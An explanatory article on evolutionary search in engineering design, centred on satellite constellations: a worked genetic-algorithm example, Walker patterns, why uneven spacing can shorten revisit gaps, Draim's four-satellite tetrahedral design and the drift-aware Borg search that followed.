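# Engineering designs found by evolutionary search: satellite constellations, antennas, trusses and circuits, and how predictable such designs are

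## How an evolutionary algorithm designs an object

Evolutionary algorithms are computer search procedures that engineers use to design things, and they sometimes produce designs that specialists did not expect. One produced a lopsided constellation of satellites (a group that does one job together) that stayed in contact with the ground for longer than an evenly spaced one. This result surprised engineers with years of experience in aerospace, according to Purdue News' *Genetic algorithms 'naturally select' better satellite orbits* (2001).

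The idea of using Darwin's principles to solve problems automatically goes back to the 1950s. Eiben and Schoenauer's *Evolutionary Computing* traces the methods to the 1960s, when Fogel and Holland in the United States and Rechenberg and Schwefel in Germany developed three versions separately. Since the early 1990s researchers have treated these as variants of one technology. All of them keep a population of candidate designs, score every candidate, and make new ones by varying and recombining the best. The best-known variant, the genetic algorithm, stores each design as a string of values and makes these changes to the strings.

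### One generation by hand

The engineer starts with an encoding, a rule that turns a string of values into a design. For example, three numbers can describe the arrangement of three satellites in circular orbits of the same height. The first two are the distances, in degrees along the equator, from the point where the first orbit crosses it to the points where the second and third do. The last is the angle at which all three orbits tilt to the equator. The string (120, 240, 50) then describes a regular constellation, and (30, 200, 60) describes a lopsided one.

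Early genetic algorithms stored each number in binary. Twelve bits can express an angle between 0 and 360 degrees in steps of about 0.09 degrees, which is fine enough for most purposes. But a tiny change to a design may require several bits to flip at once, as in going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000). Storing ordinary decimal numbers avoids this problem.

The program then creates a first population of designs, usually at random within limits the engineer has set. Some engineers add a few designs they already know are good, though Eiben and Schoenauer warn that biasing the population the wrong way is worse than not biasing it at all.

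The fitness function then computes a score for each design, which the search uses to rank them. For a constellation, a simulator moves the satellites along their orbits and records when each point on the ground has one in view. The score here is the maximum revisit time, the longest interval during which a point on the ground has no satellite in view, so lower is better. Eiben and Schoenauer estimate that computing fitness takes 99% of the computing time in most real problems. In *General Framework for the Reconfiguration of Satellite Constellations*, Ferringer (2009) needed about a minute on one processor core to evaluate a single rearrangement of the GPS satellites.

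Here is a population of four. The scores are invented.

| Design | Second orbit (degrees) | Third orbit (degrees) | Tilt (degrees) | Longest gap (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 240 | 50 | 95 |
| B | 30 | 200 | 60 | 80 |
| C | 90 | 300 | 40 | 110 |
| D | 150 | 170 | 70 | 88 |

Selection decides which designs become parents. The textbook chapter *Gradient-Free Optimization* describes a tournament method, in which the program pairs the candidates at random and keeps the better of each pair, then pairs all the candidates at random again and repeats the comparison. Suppose the first round pairs A with C and B with D, and A and B win. The second round pairs A with B and C with D, and B and D win. The parents are then A, B, B and D. The best design, here B, always gets two places, and the worst, here C, gets none.

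Crossover makes children by exchanging parts of the parents' strings. Cutting A and B after the first number and swapping the tails produces the children E (120, 200, 60) and F (30, 240, 50). Cutting B and D after the second number and swapping the tails produces G (30, 200, 70) and H (150, 170, 60).

Mutation then changes each value with a small probability. In this example, it changes only the second number of G, from 200 to 215.

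| Design | Second orbit (degrees) | Third orbit (degrees) | Tilt (degrees) | Longest gap (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 120 | 200 | 60 | 91 |
| F | 30 | 240 | 50 | 84 |
| G | 30 | 215 | 70 | 74 |
| H | 150 | 170 | 60 | 97 |

In the simplest version, the children replace all the parents. Many programs also keep the best parent, which is called elitism, so that the best score can never get worse. Here B replaces H, and the new population is G, B, F and E. The best score has fallen from 80 minutes to 74, and the average from about 93 to about 82.

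Crossover of this kind only reshuffles numbers that are already in the population. Once C had dropped out, its 90, 300 and 40 were gone, and the one new number in the second table, 215, came from mutation. Programs that store decimal numbers therefore often blend the parents instead. For example, one child of A and B might be their average, (75, 220, 55). In some recent systems, a language model writes the variations. Whatever the method, once all the members of a population have become alike, the search no longer explores, though every member must still be scored. Eiben and Schoenauer call this premature convergence, and much of the skill in running such a search lies in preventing it.

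A real run is larger. The textbook's rule of thumb is a population about ten times the number of variables, which gives thirty designs for this problem. The textbook's demonstration on a simple test function runs 40 candidates for 50 generations. The Purdue program went through hundreds of thousands of combinations.

The run stops when it reaches its computing limit, or when the best score has not improved for several generations. The method has no mathematical test for whether the winner is the best possible design. Because much of the procedure is random, a second run may produce a different design. Eiben and Schoenauer consider a single run meaningless as evidence about an algorithm and recommend more than 15 runs. But they say a designer who needs just one very good antenna can welcome widely varying results and keep the best.

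### Scores with jumps and many peaks

The usual alternative is a gradient method, which computes the slope of the score at the current design, steps in the direction of fastest improvement, and repeats until the slope is flat. The method requires the score to vary smoothly. The survey *Evolutionary Algorithms in Approximate Computing* (2021) contrasts such methods with evolutionary algorithms, which require only that the score can be evaluated.

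Many engineering scores are not smooth, sometimes because a variable can only be a whole number. *When to use gradient-free optimizers*, a guide for users of the optimisation software OpenMDAO, gives the number of blades as an example. A design can't have 2.2 or 2.9 blades, so the score has no slope with respect to that variable.

Satellite coverage also has jumps, but for a different reason. Suppose a satellite is briefly visible from a ground station in the middle of what would otherwise be a two-hour gap, so the longest gap is about an hour. If the orbit is tilted by a fraction of a degree and the satellite no longer rises above the horizon, the longest gap jumps to two hours. This jump can't be predicted from how steeply the longest gap changes with tilt just before it.

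Then there is the matter of many peaks, or many valleys where a low score is good. A design is a local optimum if no small change improves it, and a global optimum if nothing anywhere is better. A one-variable example shows how a gradient method confuses the two. Let the score to be minimised be

f(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x

This curve has one valley near x = −1.04, where the score is about −0.31, and a shallower one near x = 0.96, where it is about 0.29. A ridge of height 1.01 separates them. The slope is 4x(x² − 1) + 0.3. At x = 0.5 the slope is −1.2, so downhill is to the right. A search that starts there and takes steps of a tenth of the slope goes to 0.62, 0.74 and 0.85, and eventually settles at 0.96. Every step improves the score, but the search ends in the shallower valley. To leave it, the search would have to accept worse scores as it climbed the ridge, which the rule forbids.

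Smith (1999), in *Application of Optimization Techniques to the Design and Maintenance of Satellite Constellations*, runs steepest descent, the simplest gradient method, twice on the same two-dimensional surface. The first run finds the lowest point, but the second, with a slightly different step size, converges on the wrong minimum. Ferringer, reviewing Smith's comparison of methods for constellation design, reports that the local searches reached incorrect solutions and were sensitive to where they started, while the genetic algorithm avoided these problems and found designs that were not intuitive.

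A population helps because its members start scattered over the whole range, so some probably begin in the deeper valley. Crossover and mutation can also put a child across a ridge in one step. Both effects raise the odds of getting near the global optimum but do not guarantee it.

Not every hard problem calls for evolution. *Gradient-Free Optimization* argues that engineers far too often assume a complicated problem must have many valleys, when the way to establish this is to find a second one. Restarting a gradient method from several places may work just as well. In the example above, a start at x = −0.5 leads straight to the right answer. The computation needed to search without gradients also grows steeply with the number of variables. Even Eiben and Schoenauer, who advocate evolutionary methods, advise against competing with good numerical methods where those apply. Small constellations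 seem a fair case for evolutionary search, since they have few variables and the jumps in the score are real. By Ferringer's account, earlier work involved a lot of experimenting with settings, doubtful reliability and heavy computation.

### Two objectives at once

The search described so far uses one score, but designers of constellations often care about two. These are the maximum revisit time and the average revisit time, which is the mean length of the gaps in coverage at a point on the ground. Williams, Crossley and Lang, whose abstract Purdue News printed with its report, found that improving one often worsens the other.

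With two scores, "better" needs a definition. One design dominates another, in the sense named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if it is at least as good on both objectives and strictly better on one. Take four designs, again with invented scores in minutes, written as (average, maximum):

- P (20, 90)
- Q (30, 60)
- R (35, 70)
- S (45, 50)

Q dominates R because 30 is less than 35 and 60 is less than 70. In every other pair, neither design dominates. P has a better average than Q but a worse maximum, and S has a better maximum than Q but a worse average. P, Q and S form the Pareto front, the set of designs that no other design dominates. Switching from one of them to any other available design can improve one objective only by worsening the other.

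Minimising a weighted sum of the two scores can miss good compromises. If Q's maximum were 80 instead of 60, still nothing would dominate Q, but no choice of weights would select it, because Q beats P only if the average carries less than half of the weight, and beats S only if the average carries more than two thirds. Multi-objective evolutionary algorithms therefore rank designs directly by dominance. NSGA-2, the one that Ferringer builds on, gives the undominated designs first rank, sets them aside, gives second rank to the undominated designs among the remainder, and so on. When it must choose between designs of the same rank, it selects those with fewer close neighbours, which spreads the population along the front. One run then yields a range of compromises from which a person has to choose.

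### What people decide and what the search decides

Picking a design from the front is the last of many human decisions. According to *Evolutionary Computation in High Energy Physics* (2008), the hardest are defining the problem, the encoding and the fitness function at the start, which all require knowledge of the subject.

The encoding determines which designs the search can reach. With the three numbers used above, the search can never return a constellation with elliptical orbits. If the engineer had used a single number for a common spacing, it could not have returned a lopsided constellation either. The limits on each variable narrow the range of designs further. If the tilt can only range from 0 to 90 degrees, the search cannot find orbits that circle against the Earth's rotation.

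The fitness function defines what counts as a good design, and it is very often the only information about the problem that the algorithm receives. If it measures gaps in satellite coverage only between 20 and 60 degrees of latitude, a gap at the equator does not affect a design's score. The program computes the score using a simulator, which is a model of the physics. If the simulator leaves out a physical effect, that effect cannot raise or lower any candidate's score. In *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms*, Hornby, Globus, Linden and colleagues (2006) state that the method can be used only where fast and accurate simulators are available.

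The search then finds the combination of values. In designing an antenna for a NASA mission, Hornby and his colleagues chose the algorithm, its settings and the basic form, a single wire, and the search found the wire's configuration. For the constellation, the search determined how far apart the satellites fly, and it produced uneven spacing that nobody had requested or ruled out. William Crossley, who led the Purdue work, describes the output of a genetic algorithm as a good starting point that still needs refinement.

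### What there is to predict

Someone who has made all these choices might try to predict the result before starting the run. This could mean any of four things.

- The form of the design: the values in the winning string, or at least their pattern. For three satellites, this means saying whether the orbits will be evenly spaced and, if not, where the wide gap will lie.
- Its score: how short the longest gap will be, or by how much the design will beat the baseline, the conventional design with which the engineers compare it.
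- Its behaviour under the tested conditions: what else the design does in the situations that the simulator ran, and that a single number hides, such as the latitudes and hours at which the gaps fall.
- Its behaviour outside those conditions: how coverage changes when a satellite fails, say, or after the orbits have drifted for five years, if the simulator included neither.

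## Why small satellite constellations can work better when unevenly spaced

Purdue's unevenly spaced constellation surprised engineers because even spacing is standard. Even spacing is right for many missions, but it works less well for a few satellites in low orbits, mostly because of geometry.

An orbital plane is the flat surface, passing through the centre of the Earth, in which a satellite travels. Its inclination is its angle to the equator, and its node is the point where the satellite crosses the equator heading north. The plane keeps almost the same direction in space while the Earth turns once a day, so engineers measure the node as an angle from a fixed direction among the stars. The first two numbers in the previous section's three-number strings were the nodes of the second and third orbits, measured from the node of the first.

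A satellite usually counts as in view of a place on the ground only when it is at least 5 or 10 degrees above the horizon. Ferringer gives the example of one satellite about 1,600 km up, in an orbit inclined at 45 degrees, as seen from Los Angeles over 24 hours. In the first nine hours it comes into view five times, for about 20 minutes each, with gaps of about an hour and three quarters. Then the Earth's rotation carries Los Angeles away from the orbital plane, and the satellite stays out of view for 12 hours 52 minutes.

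Ferringer then adds two more satellites, a little further along almost the same plane, but the longest gap shrinks only to 12 hours 44 minutes. Satellites that share a plane all go out of view at about the same time, so they do little to shorten each other's long gaps. To shorten those gaps, a designer has to put satellites in different planes and decide how far apart the planes should be.

### The Walker rule

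The usual answer comes from J. G. Walker, who worked out a systematic way of building symmetrical constellations around 1970. In a Walker constellation all the orbits are circular and have the same height and inclination. Three whole numbers fix the rest: the number of satellites T, the number of planes P, and the phasing F. The designer

- divides the satellites equally among the planes and spaces them evenly around each one
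- spaces the nodes evenly around the equator, 360/P degrees apart
- moves the satellites in each plane forward by F × 360/T degrees compared with those in the plane before.

A constellation of six satellites in three planes with F = 1 has two satellites in each plane, on opposite sides of the Earth. The nodes are 120 degrees apart, and the forward shift is 60 degrees.

| Plane | Node (degrees) | Positions of its satellites along the orbit, from the node (degrees) |
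|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 and 180 |
| 2 | 120 | 60 and 240 |
| 3 | 240 | 120 and 300 |

One more shift of 60 degrees, from the third plane back round to the first, gives 180 and 360 degrees, the positions that the first plane's satellites already occupy. The pattern therefore continues unbroken all the way round, which happens only when F is a whole number. *A Semi-Analytical Method for Calculating Revisit Time for Satellite Constellations* (Crisp, Livadiotti and Roberts, 2018) uses the standard shorthand, which puts the inclination first, so this constellation at an inclination of 50 degrees is written 50:6/3/1.

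The rule allows only four patterns for three satellites. They can all share one plane, or each can have its own plane with F equal to 0, 1 or 2. The designer then has only the height and the inclination to choose.

Symmetrical constellations suit missions that need continuous coverage of the whole Earth. Such a mission fails if any place loses coverage at any moment, so its success depends on the largest gap in the pattern. In a symmetrical pattern, every satellite has the same arrangement of neighbours. Moving one satellite towards a neighbour shrinks the gap between them but enlarges the gap on the other side. Walker showed in 1970 that five satellites at geosynchronous altitude, about 35,800 km, could keep at least one satellite 12.3 degrees or more above the horizon everywhere on Earth. According to Ferringer, five was the fewest known to provide continuous global coverage until John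 Draim used elliptical orbits to do it with four.

Lower orbits need far more satellites. Turner, in *Constellation Design Considerations for Smallsats*, examines Walker patterns of 56 satellites in eight planes at 600 km. If a satellite must be at least 10 degrees above the horizon to count, even these patterns continuously cover only a band 20 to 30 degrees of latitude wide in each hemisphere.

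Giving all the satellites the same height and inclination also keeps the spacing between their orbital planes constant. The Earth's bulge at the equator slowly turns every orbital plane, and for circular orbits the rate depends on height and inclination, so planes that share both turn together. This holds for uneven spacing too, so it is not a reason to space the nodes equally. Traditional designers did not always require equal spacing either. In the polar constellations that Lüders introduced in 1961, which cover the Earth in continuous strips, the best separation between planes is sometimes unequal.

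### Three satellites and a site on the ground

At 600 km, with the same 10-degree limit, a satellite covers about 2% of the Earth's surface at any moment. Three satellites together cover less than 6%, so there will be gaps however they are arranged. Higher satellites cover more. According to Purdue News, three satellites 20,000 miles up can provide constant communication. But they also have to withstand more radiation, carry larger power supplies and launch on larger rockets. A mission with few satellites in low orbit has to accept gaps, so its designer has to consider how long each place waits for the next pass.

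Engineers call this sparse or discontinuous coverage. *Optimization of Repeat Ground Track Constellation Design for Complex Discontinuous Regional Coverage*, a thesis from California Polytechnic State University, describes design for continuous coverage as well established and strategies for discontinuous regional coverage as underdeveloped. *Route theory for optimal design of satellite constellations to minimize revisit time* also treats the two as different problems, with different orbits and design methods.

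Even spacing can still suit a small constellation. Turner gives the example of orbits directly above the equator. With two satellites on opposite sides of such an orbit, 1,250 km up, one passes over any given place on the equator every hour, and with four evenly spaced satellites, one passes every half hour. Equal spacing in the orbit produces equal gaps between passes in this case, but often doesn't when the satellites are in inclined orbits in several planes.

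A simplified calculation illustrates why. Three satellites fly in separate orbital planes, each inclined at 50 degrees. Each time the Earth's rotation carries a site on the ground under one of the planes, it counts as one short pass. This ignores where the satellite is along its orbit at that moment. In reality, a high satellite may appear on several successive orbits, as one did over Los Angeles, and a low one with a narrow view may miss the site altogether.

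A site meets each plane twice a day, once under the half of the orbit where the satellite travels north and once under the half where it travels south. Let d be the number of hours from the first meeting to the second. At the equator the two halves are on opposite sides of the Earth, so d is 12. Further north they draw together, until they meet at latitude 50. For a site at latitude φ and an orbit of inclination i,

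d = 12 − 2x/15, where sin x = tan φ / tan i

Here x is how far east of its node, in degrees, the orbit reaches the site's latitude, and 15 is the number of degrees the Earth turns in an hour. At latitude 30.8, tan φ / tan 50° is 0.5, so x is 30 degrees and d is 8 hours. Sites in the southern hemisphere have the same gaps in reverse order.

Walker's rule requires the planes to be 120 degrees apart, so the site reaches each plane 8 hours after the one before. At the equator, the first satellite passes at 0:00 and 12:00, the second at 8:00 and 20:00, and the third at 16:00 and 4:00. The six passes are exactly four hours apart, which is the best possible spacing for six passes a day.

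Near latitude 31, the first satellite passes at 0:00 and 8:00, the second at 8:00 and 16:00, and the third at 16:00 and 0:00. Each satellite's second pass coincides with the next satellite's first, so the site's six passes occur at only three different times, 8 hours apart.

Separating the planes by 80, 80 and 200 degrees avoids this. The site now reaches the second plane 5 hours 20 minutes after the first, and the third 5 hours 20 minutes after that.

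| Separation of planes (degrees) | Site | Pass times | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 120, 120 | Equator | 0:00, 4:00, 8:00, 12:00, 16:00, 20:00 | 4 h |
| 120, 120, 120 | Latitude 31 | 0:00, 8:00, 16:00 (two passes each time) | 8 h |
| 80, 80, 200 | Equator | 0:00, 5:20, 10:40, 12:00, 17:20, 22:40 | 5 h 20 min |
| 80, 80, 200 | Latitude 31 | 0:00, 5:20, 8:00, 10:40, 13:20, 18:40 | 5 h 20 min |

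The longest gap is also 5 hours 20 minutes at every latitude in between. The figure of 80 degrees comes from setting two gaps equal. If a site near latitude 31 reaches the three planes s hours apart, its last pass of the day is at hour 8 + 2s, which leaves 16 − 2s hours until the first pass of the next day. That gap equals s when s is 5 hours 20 minutes, and the Earth turns 80 degrees in that time.

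Even spacing is still better close to the equator. Its longest gap in this band is 16 − d hours, which stays below 5 hours 20 minutes up to about latitude 12. But a fitness function based on maximum revisit time scores the whole band by its worst-served site. The uneven constellation therefore scores 5 hours 20 minutes, which is better than the 8 hours for even spacing.

Extending the band reverses the result. At latitude 46, d is 4 hours, and the evenly spaced planes again give a pass every four hours, while the uneven ones leave a gap of 9 hours 20 minutes. Even spacing would therefore be better for a mission that had to serve everywhere up to latitude 46, although a third arrangement might beat both. To predict whether even spacing is best for three low satellites at a 50-degree inclination, one also has to know which latitudes count towards the score.

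### The studies of 1997 to 2001

According to Crisp and colleagues, Lang and Hanson did the first work on shortening the longest gap, varying the constellation's inclination and configuration. Lang later applied a genetic algorithm to the same problem.

George (1997), in *Optimization of Satellite Constellations for Discontinuous Global Coverage via Genetic Algorithms*, looked for constellations of four, five and six satellites with the shortest maximum revisit time over the whole Earth. He found that the best designs were generally not symmetrical and could sometimes perform twice as well as Walker constellations, though a factor of two was the favourable end of his results. The illustration above used a band chosen to suit one arrangement, but George scored the whole globe, so asymmetry can evidently help without such a choice.

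In a second study, *Satellite Constellation Design for Zonal Coverage Using Genetic Algorithms* (1998), the Purdue researchers Ely, Crossley and Williams allowed elliptical orbits. Earlier methods had assumed circular orbits, they wrote, because these kept the mathematics manageable. They wanted to cover a band of latitudes completely, with as few satellites as possible and at the lowest possible altitude.

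Elliptical orbits suit that purpose. A constellation of circular orbits covers both hemispheres equally, even if all the customers live in the north. A satellite in an elliptical orbit moves slowest at its highest point, so a designer can make it spend more time over one hemisphere. Allowing elliptical orbits makes the set of possible designs larger and more complicated, and the researchers could search it only numerically. They reported that a genetic algorithm with several objectives could find efficient designs, though their abstract gives no figure for the saving. Because the goal was unbroken coverage, the study supports relaxing the traditional rules more than it supports uneven spacing in sparse constellations.

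Crossley and Williams (2000) returned to discontinuous coverage in *Engineering Optimization*, looking for constellations with the shortest revisit time. They varied the number of satellites and the size of the circle each satellite covers, and they considered both the whole Earth and bands of latitude. They compared a genetic algorithm with simulated annealing, which alters a single design at random and sometimes accepts a worse one, though less often as the run goes on. Simulated annealing seemed to need less computation, but the genetic algorithm could produce several different designs with the same revisit time in one run.

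The second finding limits prediction. If different constellations have equal scores, knowing the best possible score would not be enough to deduce which constellation the search would return. The first finding suggests nothing is special about evolution here, since another method that can handle jumps and many peaks could do the same job, and in this comparison did so with less computation.

The last of the four studies, by Williams, Crossley and Lang, appeared in 2001 and was the basis for the Purdue press release. The search varied the distances between satellites, their headings as they crossed the equator, and their heights. According to Purdue News, conventionally designed constellations of three or four low satellites left a ground station out of contact for about four orbital periods a day, and the new constellation reduced this to three. A period is about 90 minutes, so the blackout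 fell from roughly six hours to four and a half.

The figures make much more sense as the longest single gap in contact than as the total time out of touch each day, though the release's wording suggests the total. They can hardly be totals, because Ferringer's satellite was in view of Los Angeles for only about 2 hours 20 minutes a day. Three such satellites that never overlapped would give 7 hours of contact and leave 17 without it, and satellites only a few hundred miles up would be in view for even less time. The earlier searches had also set out to minimise the longest gap. If that is what the figures measure, the new design cut the maximum revisit time by a quarter.

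A quarter is a plausible gain, smaller than the third in the simplified illustration and the half in George's best cases. But the Purdue design has a different form. Crossley describes constellations in which two satellites are very far apart and the third is very close to the second, while the illustration's spacing of 80, 80 and 200 degrees has no close pair. The illustration explains uneven spacing in general, but this particular arrangement could not have been predicted from it.

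The evidence for the claim has some weak points. The release does not give the inclination, the spacing or the latitudes served, so the result cannot be recomputed. Crossley, who had helped to write the program, is the only source for the report that the experienced engineers were surprised. He says in the release that the new constellations "outperform significantly" those from the traditional approach, but the wording in the abstract printed below it is "appear to outperform". He also remarks that the output of a genetic algorithm needs fine tuning, so it is unclear whether the search alone produced the improvement from four periods to three or whether refinement contributed. Purdue News reported in 2001 that the design was under consideration for defence satellites, which does not mean that it had flown.

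Newer evidence points the other way. Crossley and Williams argued that gradient-free methods were necessary because practical coverage calculations give scores with no usable slope. *Differentiable Satellite Constellation Configuration via Relaxed Coverage and Revisit Objectives* (Kacker, 2026) replaces these scores, which change in jumps, with smoothed ones that do have a slope. Its gradient method reached a geometry equivalent to a Walker constellation within about 750 evaluations. A genetic algorithm, simulated annealing and another gradient-free search all stalled at significantly worse revisit times, even with about four times as many evaluations.

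Kacker's result does not contradict George's, since different missions have different best constellations. But it does show that a genetic algorithm may produce an irregular design either because irregular spacing is better for the mission or because the search stopped before it reached a better regular design. Designers can tell which by comparing the design with good Walker constellations for the same mission. George and the Purdue group both compared their designs with conventional ones, and these comparisons are their strongest evidence. Some recent work, such as *Optimal Design of Satellite Constellation Configurations with Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (Williams Rogers and Won, 2025), uses exact methods that can prove a design optimal.

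### Longest gap and average gap

The 2001 Purdue paper was mainly about the conflict between maximum and average revisit time. The conflict was unexpected, since adding passes tends to shorten both. It arises because the average at a single site depends on how many separate passes there are and hardly at all on when they happen. For example, six short passes in a day leave six gaps that add up to about 24 hours, so the average gap is about 4 hours however unequal the gaps are.

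The three satellites in the illustration show this at about latitude 24, where d is 9 hours. With evenly spaced planes, the passes come at 0:00, 1:00, 8:00, 9:00, 16:00 and 17:00. With unevenly spaced planes, they come at 0:00, 5:20, 9:00, 10:40, 14:20 and 19:40. The average gap is 4 hours in both cases, but the longest gap is 7 hours with even spacing and 5 hours 20 minutes with uneven spacing. A search that scored designs only by their average gap would rate the two equally.

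When a constellation is scored over many sites, improving the average revisit time can worsen the maximum. Ferringer explains that if the goal is to minimise the maximum, extra visits to one place over another are wasted. Those visits still improve the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a constellation gives each of two sites four evenly spaced passes a day. Every gap is 6 hours, so the average and the maximum are both 6. Satellites pass most often over latitudes close to their inclination, so a change of inclination could give the first site eight evenly spaced passes and the second only three. The gaps would then be 3 hours at the first site and 8 at the second. The average over the two sites would improve from 6 hours to 5.5, while the maximum would worsen from 6 to 8.

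Both the maximum and the average gap can mislead when used alone. Ferringer points out that designers rarely rely on just the maximum, because one unusually long gap at one place can make a constellation look bad when its coverage is otherwise much better. The average can hide large differences between latitudes. *Alternative Methods of Describing Satellite Revisit Rate* (Schnee, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) discusses three weather satellites in polar orbits, whose operators might describe them as giving an update every four hours, which is an average over time and over the globe.

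A third measure, the mean response time, is the average wait from a random moment until the next pass. It gives long gaps more weight, because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. Each gap of g hours contributes g²/2, and the sum of these divided by 24 is the mean wait in hours. For the passes at latitude 24, it is 3 hours 8 minutes with even planes and 2 hours 12 minutes with uneven ones, so it reflects the bunching of passes, which the average gap does not.

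Designers who consider several measures must still choose between them. NOAA (2024), the American weather and ocean agency, compared constellations that it had optimised separately for different measures, including the longest gap, and concluded that the best on one measure was likely not the best on the others. Similarly, if the Purdue design's 90-minute gain is in the longest gap, its average gap could be better or worse than that of the conventional constellation. The press release does not give the average gap.

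## Four satellites that cover almost the whole Earth

Scores such as the longest gap in coverage don't include the cost of keeping satellites in their designed orbits. An old question is how few satellites can keep every point on Earth in view at all times, and this cost made the best-known answer impractical.

### From five satellites to four

Walker (1970), in *Circular Orbit Patterns Providing Continuous Whole Earth Coverage*, considered four satellites at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, a solid with four identical triangular faces. The satellites could hold this arrangement only for a moment, because satellites in different orbits constantly change their relative positions. At that moment, if they were at the height where an orbit takes 24 hours, every point on Earth would have a satellite at least 11 degrees above the horizon.

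Later in the orbit it fails completely. Walker pointed out that four satellites in circular orbits of equal size must each cross the plane of the other three twice per orbit. This is because half an orbit carries every satellite to the opposite point above the Earth, which turns the tetrahedron into its mirror image, and a tetrahedron cannot change smoothly into its mirror image without going flat on the way. All four satellites then lie in one plane, and at least one point on the ground has none above its horizon. Walker concluded that continuous coverage needed at least five satellites, the number in his own constellation.

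Walker considered only circular orbits. He thought elliptical orbits helped in covering a single hemisphere, but that circular ones were better for covering the whole Earth. John Draim dropped this restriction in the solution he published in 1986. A satellite in an elliptical orbit is not at the same distance on the opposite side after half a period, so the tetrahedron need not become flat. Walker's argument still holds for equal circular orbits.

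*Tetrahedral multi-satellite continuous-coverage constellation*, the patent Draim filed in 1985, gives all four orbits the same period and an inclination of 33 degrees, with nodes 90 degrees apart. At its farthest, each satellite is about 1.8 times as far from the Earth's centre as at its nearest. Two satellites make their closest approach over the northern hemisphere and two over the southern. The tetrahedron they form keeps changing shape but always encloses the whole Earth, so every point on the ground has a satellite above the horizon. This requires a period of at least 27 hours, and even at 48 hours the highest satellite in the sky is sometimes only 2.1 degrees up, where a hill or a building can block it.

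### Why the orbits drift

Draim's proof applies to four points that move forever on perfect ellipses. Real satellites drift off those ellipses because the Earth is not a perfect sphere and the Sun and Moon also pull on them.

An orbit's axis is the line through the Earth's centre at right angles to the orbital plane, and its angle to the Earth's own axis is the inclination. The Earth's equatorial bulge pulls the orbit towards the plane of the equator, but the orbit responds like a spinning top. Its axis swings slowly in a circle around the Earth's axis, and the inclination stays the same. This is the slow turning of orbital planes mentioned in the previous section.

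The Sun has a similar effect in a different direction. It pulls a satellite slightly more strongly than it pulls the Earth when the satellite is on the side of its orbit nearer the Sun, and slightly less strongly when it is on the far side. These differences pull the orbit towards the plane in which the Earth circles the Sun, which is tilted 23.4 degrees from the equator. The Moon travels close to that plane and adds to the pull.

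In low orbits the bulge dominates. Its effect weakens with height, while those of the Sun and Moon strengthen. At the height of a 24-hour orbit, the orbit's axis circles an intermediate direction about 7.5 degrees from the Earth's axis. A geostationary satellite starts directly above the equator, so its inclination climbs to about 15 degrees and returns to zero in a 53-year cycle. *Mission Analysis Data for Inclined Geosynchronous Orbits*, written by Graf and Wang for NASA in 1980, describes this cycle.

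If an orbit is already inclined, the effect depends on its node, which determines where the axis starts in relation to the compromise direction. As the axis circles that direction, the inclination rises for satellites with some nodes, falls for others, and hardly changes for years for others still.

The Earth's mass is uneven in other ways. For example, the equator is slightly elliptical, which makes a 24-hour satellite drift east or west. Correcting this drift takes little delta-V, the total change of velocity that a set of manoeuvres needs. Graf and Wang found that controlling the tilt of the orbit could take 100 times as much.

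By a rough calculation, a geostationary satellite needs a little under 800 m/s of velocity change to cancel the drift of its orbit's axis for 6,000 days (16.4 years). The axis circles a direction 7.5 degrees away once every 53 years, so it moves 2π × 7.5 / 53, or about 0.89 degrees, a year. The satellite travels at 3,075 m/s, so turning its path by one degree takes 3,075 × π/180, or about 54 m/s.

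Draim argued that Earth's equatorial bulge would turn all four orbital planes equally and so leave the coverage intact. He also argued that the ellipses would rotate within their planes by only a degree or two a year, which a little station-keeping could correct. But he doesn't discuss the Sun and Moon in his patent, and they shift the four planes by different amounts because the planes have different nodes. He counted greater height as an advantage because the bulge affects higher orbits less, but the Sun and Moon affect them more.

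The proof still shows that four satellites on those paths would cover the Earth. The propellant needed to keep them there is a separate question, which Walker also set aside by assuming near-perfect station-keeping.

*Low cost satellite constellations for nearly continuous global coverage* (Singh, Whittecar and colleagues, 2020) credits Chao with noting in 1992 that Draim's orbits could be expensive to maintain. Patrick Reed of Cornell University, a co-author of the paper, described the problem in *A New Way of Designing Global Satellite Missions* (2020), an article from NCSA, the supercomputing centre that hosted their search. He said Draim's constellation would lose up to 60% of its coverage performance relatively quickly unless it carried a huge amount of fuel, so nobody built it.

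### A search that includes the drift

Singh's team, mostly from the Aerospace Corporation, an American space research organisation, added these forces to the simulator and made delta-V one of the scores.

Six numbers describe a satellite's orbit and position: the size and shape of the ellipse, the inclination, the node, the direction of the lowest point within the plane, and the satellite's position along the orbit. The team treated periods of 24 and 48 hours as separate problems. The period fixes the size of the ellipse, which leaves up to five numbers to choose for each satellite and up to 20 for the constellation.

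The search tried to minimise four things at once:

- the maximum revisit time anywhere on Earth
- the 95th percentile of revisit time, which a few badly served places cannot distort
- the mean response time (the average wait for a satellite) over the whole Earth
- the delta-V over 3,000 days of whichever satellite needs the most.

Scoring the neediest satellite, and not the total, favours designs in which all four need similar amounts. Operators commonly require this.

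The algorithm, Borg, is an evolutionary algorithm for problems with several objectives. During a run, it adjusts how it varies designs, how strongly it favours the better ones and how large a population it keeps. That should reduce the experimenting with settings that Ferringer, another co-author, had described in earlier work on constellations.

For each candidate, a program called SHARK calculated the satellites' motion over 3,000 days (a little more than eight years). It included the pull of the Sun and Moon and modelled the effects of the Earth's bulge and elliptical equator on its gravity. It also simulated station-keeping manoeuvres, which kept each orbit's inclination within 2.5 degrees of its starting value and the distance of its lowest point within 1,000 km of its starting value. Manoeuvres also corrected the satellites' spacing along their orbits every two weeks. The simulation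 did not control the nodes, because the team already knew that inclination control takes most of the delta-V at these heights.

The paper's abstract lists sunlight pressure among the forces that the constellations use. But the simulation left it out, on the grounds that the forces it did include generally matter more in these orbits. Any help the search got from natural forces must therefore have come from gravity.

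All this made each evaluation slow, and the search evaluated more than five million designs. Singh, Whittecar and colleagues report in *Entry to the 17th Annual Humies Awards* that it typically used over 100,000 processor cores. Reed said in a Cornell press release, *Satellite constellations harvest energy for near-total global coverage* (2020), that it took roughly a month of computing. The team took top honours in the Humies competition, according to the Aerospace Corporation.

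### How much the new designs cover

The team reported two designs in detail. The 24-hour constellation continuously covers 86% of the globe, and the 48-hour one covers 95%. Everywhere else loses coverage once a day, for about 80 minutes at most. These figures come from a grid of points one degree apart and allow for eight years of drift and station-keeping.

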